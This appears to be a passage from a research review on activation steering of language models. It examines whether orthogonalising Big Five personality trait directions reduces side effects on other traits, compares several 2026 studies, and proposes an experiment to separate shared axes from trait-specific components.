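Removing overlap worked less well in experiments with the Big Five personality traits. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the directions for openness and extraversion had a cosine of 0.68, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism had a cosine of −0.55. Making all five directions perpendicular caused a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", though the paper gives no figures. The researchers settled on separating only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suggest that traits share some structure that the model needs to write coherently, and that removing it leads to activations unlike those the model normally produces.

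Three of the same researchers then measured the side effects in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026). They compared the original directions with five ways of reducing their overlap, from partial subtraction to symmetric orthogonalisation. They steered two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, up and down on each trait, and interviewed them using items from a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. The effect of steering is the score when steered up minus the score when steered down, so it can range from −4 to 4.

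The table shows the effect on the target trait in Llama 3 8B, along with the largest effect on any other trait.

| Trait steered | Target, original | Largest side effect, original | Target, orthogonal | Largest side effect, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
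| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Averaged over the five traits, the size of the largest side effect fell only from 3.08 to 2.86. In the second model, Ministral 8B, it fell from 2.62 to 2.24. Orthogonal directions therefore did not come close to giving independent control of the traits.

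The average effect on the target traits barely changed, going from 3.08 to 3.14 in Llama and from 2.40 to 2.34 in Ministral. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of steering strength in the earlier study. The later result deserves more weight because it comes with figures, though the two studies may have orthogonalised the directions differently. In the later study, fluency fell under all five methods, with the largest drop for extraversion, from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5 when steering upwards. The baseline scores come from the earlier study, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

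The persistent side effects are weaker evidence than they seem that traits can be coupled without a shared direction, because symmetric orthogonalisation leaves part of the original overlap. If it were applied to openness and extraversion alone, the new openness direction would still have a cosine of about 0.37 with the original extraversion direction. Even a small overlap can affect behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for roles such as a sceptic steer sycophancy about as well as a purpose-built vector, although their cosines with it are below 0.17 in absolute value. It cautions that a small component can have a large effect in later layers.

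Bhandari and colleagues also averaged each trait direction over many layers before removing the overlap, so the directions may not have been perpendicular at the layer they steered. It is unclear how much this matters. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the cosine between the same two attributes could range from near zero to strongly negative depending on the layer, while Pan and colleagues found that the overlaps they measured hardly changed between layers.

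Very strong steering could explain much of the remaining spillover. Side effects of about 3 are close to the maximum of 4, and at that strength a model may write a caricature that scores high or low on several traits at once. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* lowered conscientiousness and asked about an essay for a test, the model said it hated essays, its brain hurt and it would probably fail. A judge could reasonably call that answer neurotic and disagreeable as well as careless, even if the steering directions were orthogonal. Orthogonal directions might reduce spillover more under gentler steering.

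*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) seems to have had more success by learning the Big Five vectors one after another, accounting each time for how the previous vectors have already shifted the activations. The resulting vectors are close to perpendicular, and the paper reports independent control of several traits at once. Learning a new vector may preserve a usable way to steer the trait that is lost when the shared component is subtracted from an existing vector.

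### Whether the shared part also does the intended work

Removing the shared part of a trait direction should not weaken the intended change if that part only causes side effects. If it also produces much of the intended change, removing it will weaken the edit, and side effects will shrink mostly because the model has changed less overall.

Some results support the second reading. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, removed a dominant component from steering vectors in three models. To find it, they collected activations from just before a model starts to produce the wanted behaviour, such as an angry answer or one full of emojis. They compared these with activations from prompts that did not call for the behaviour, and took the first principal component of the differences. They then subtracted it from vectors made in the usual way, by averaging activations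 over text that already shows the behaviour.

For vectors built from prompts and answers together, the steering success rate fell in every model, from 52% to 31% in Gemma, from 23% to 15% in Llama and from 53% to 33% in Qwen. For vectors built from answers alone, the rates were already low and fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

But the component was specific to each behaviour, so it was not an axis shared by many traits. Ye and colleagues also measured only the target behaviour, so we can't tell from the experiment whether side effects fell by more or less than the intended effect. The experiment does show that a dominant component can account for much of the effect on a behaviour, which is unsurprising when researchers derive the component from that behaviour.

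Another experiment in the same study suggests that removing a truly generic component can make steering stronger. The activations just before an answer also reflect the user's question and the opening words of the reply. Ye and colleagues ran each model on only those parts, with nothing that called for the target behaviour, and subtracted the resulting activations. The success rate rose from 60% with ordinary contrast vectors to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen. Pan and colleagues' correction, which nearly eliminated the "be opinionated" component, also slightly strengthened the effect on the target.

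Directions with related meanings seem to share a component that is more useful for steering. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered how models describe their own attitude to risk. Directions from descriptions of risk-taking overlapped with directions from Big Five profiles. When the other families of directions were removed one at a time, the risk-taking directions kept 72% of their effect and the Big Five directions kept 76%, so the removed overlap accounted for about a quarter of the intended change. The paper adds that an effect can survive each separate removal and still depend on the other families in combination, so the full contribution could be larger.

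A test with pairs of values is consistent with this. The directions for accuracy and social justice had a cosine of 0.54, and when Pan and colleagues asked for both values together, the correction raised the net effect by 10.5 percentage points. For technology and future generations, which had a cosine of 0.76, it lowered the net effect by 1.75 points. The developer may have wanted part of the overlap in this second pair. However, the overall gain across five combinations of values was not statistically significant, so the contrast between two of them is weak evidence.

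A top component can also contribute little to the intended trait change, even if it accounts for much of the variation between personalities. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that the directions of maximum variance did not work for steering the Big Five.

The evidence suggests that removing a component that comes from the prompt or the extraction method does little harm and may help, while removing one that related traits have in common tends to remove part of the intended effect too. Goodness and likeness to the assistant are probably in the second group, but that is a guess until someone tests them.

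### Comparing edits with the same effect on the target

A researcher could separate the two readings by splitting a trait direction into its projection on one shared axis and the residual, then steering with the full direction and with each part alone at several strengths. She would score the target trait and a range of other traits each time. As a control, she would also steer with the full direction minus a random component of matched size. The important comparison is between edits that change the target trait equally.

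Suppose the full direction raises the target by 1.0 and another trait by 0.40. If the residual part raises them by 0.8 and 0.1, steering a quarter more strongly restores the full effect on the target and raises the other trait by only about 0.13. The shared axis would then be responsible for most of the side effect. But if the residual part raises them by 0.5 and 0.2, doubling its strength produces the same effects as the full direction. Removing the axis would then have done no more than reducing the steering strength. This arithmetic assumes that effects grow in proportion to strength, so the experiment needs to test several strengths.

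A second check is to steer with the shared part alone. If this raises the other traits but barely changes the target trait, the shared part causes side effects while contributing little to the intended effect. If it also raises the target trait, developers will have to accept some spillover or find another way to produce that trait.

None of these studies removed only the Assistant Axis, or only an evaluative axis, from a trait edit and then measured the other traits. Lu and colleagues' activation capping limits how far the model itself can drift. Removing the common misalignment direction acts on a model that is already misaligned. Hahm and colleagues' overlap control removed the second behaviour's own vector rather than a broad axis. Ong and colleagues removed a shared component only from the cosines they used for prediction and left the steering unchanged.

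The missing experiment would mostly require steering and scoring, because Lu and colleagues have already extracted 240 trait directions and the Assistant Axis in three open models. Researchers could edit playfulness or pedantry, traits on which the two views disagree, and remove first the Assistant Axis and then an evaluative axis from the edits. The results could show which axis matters more to the spillover.
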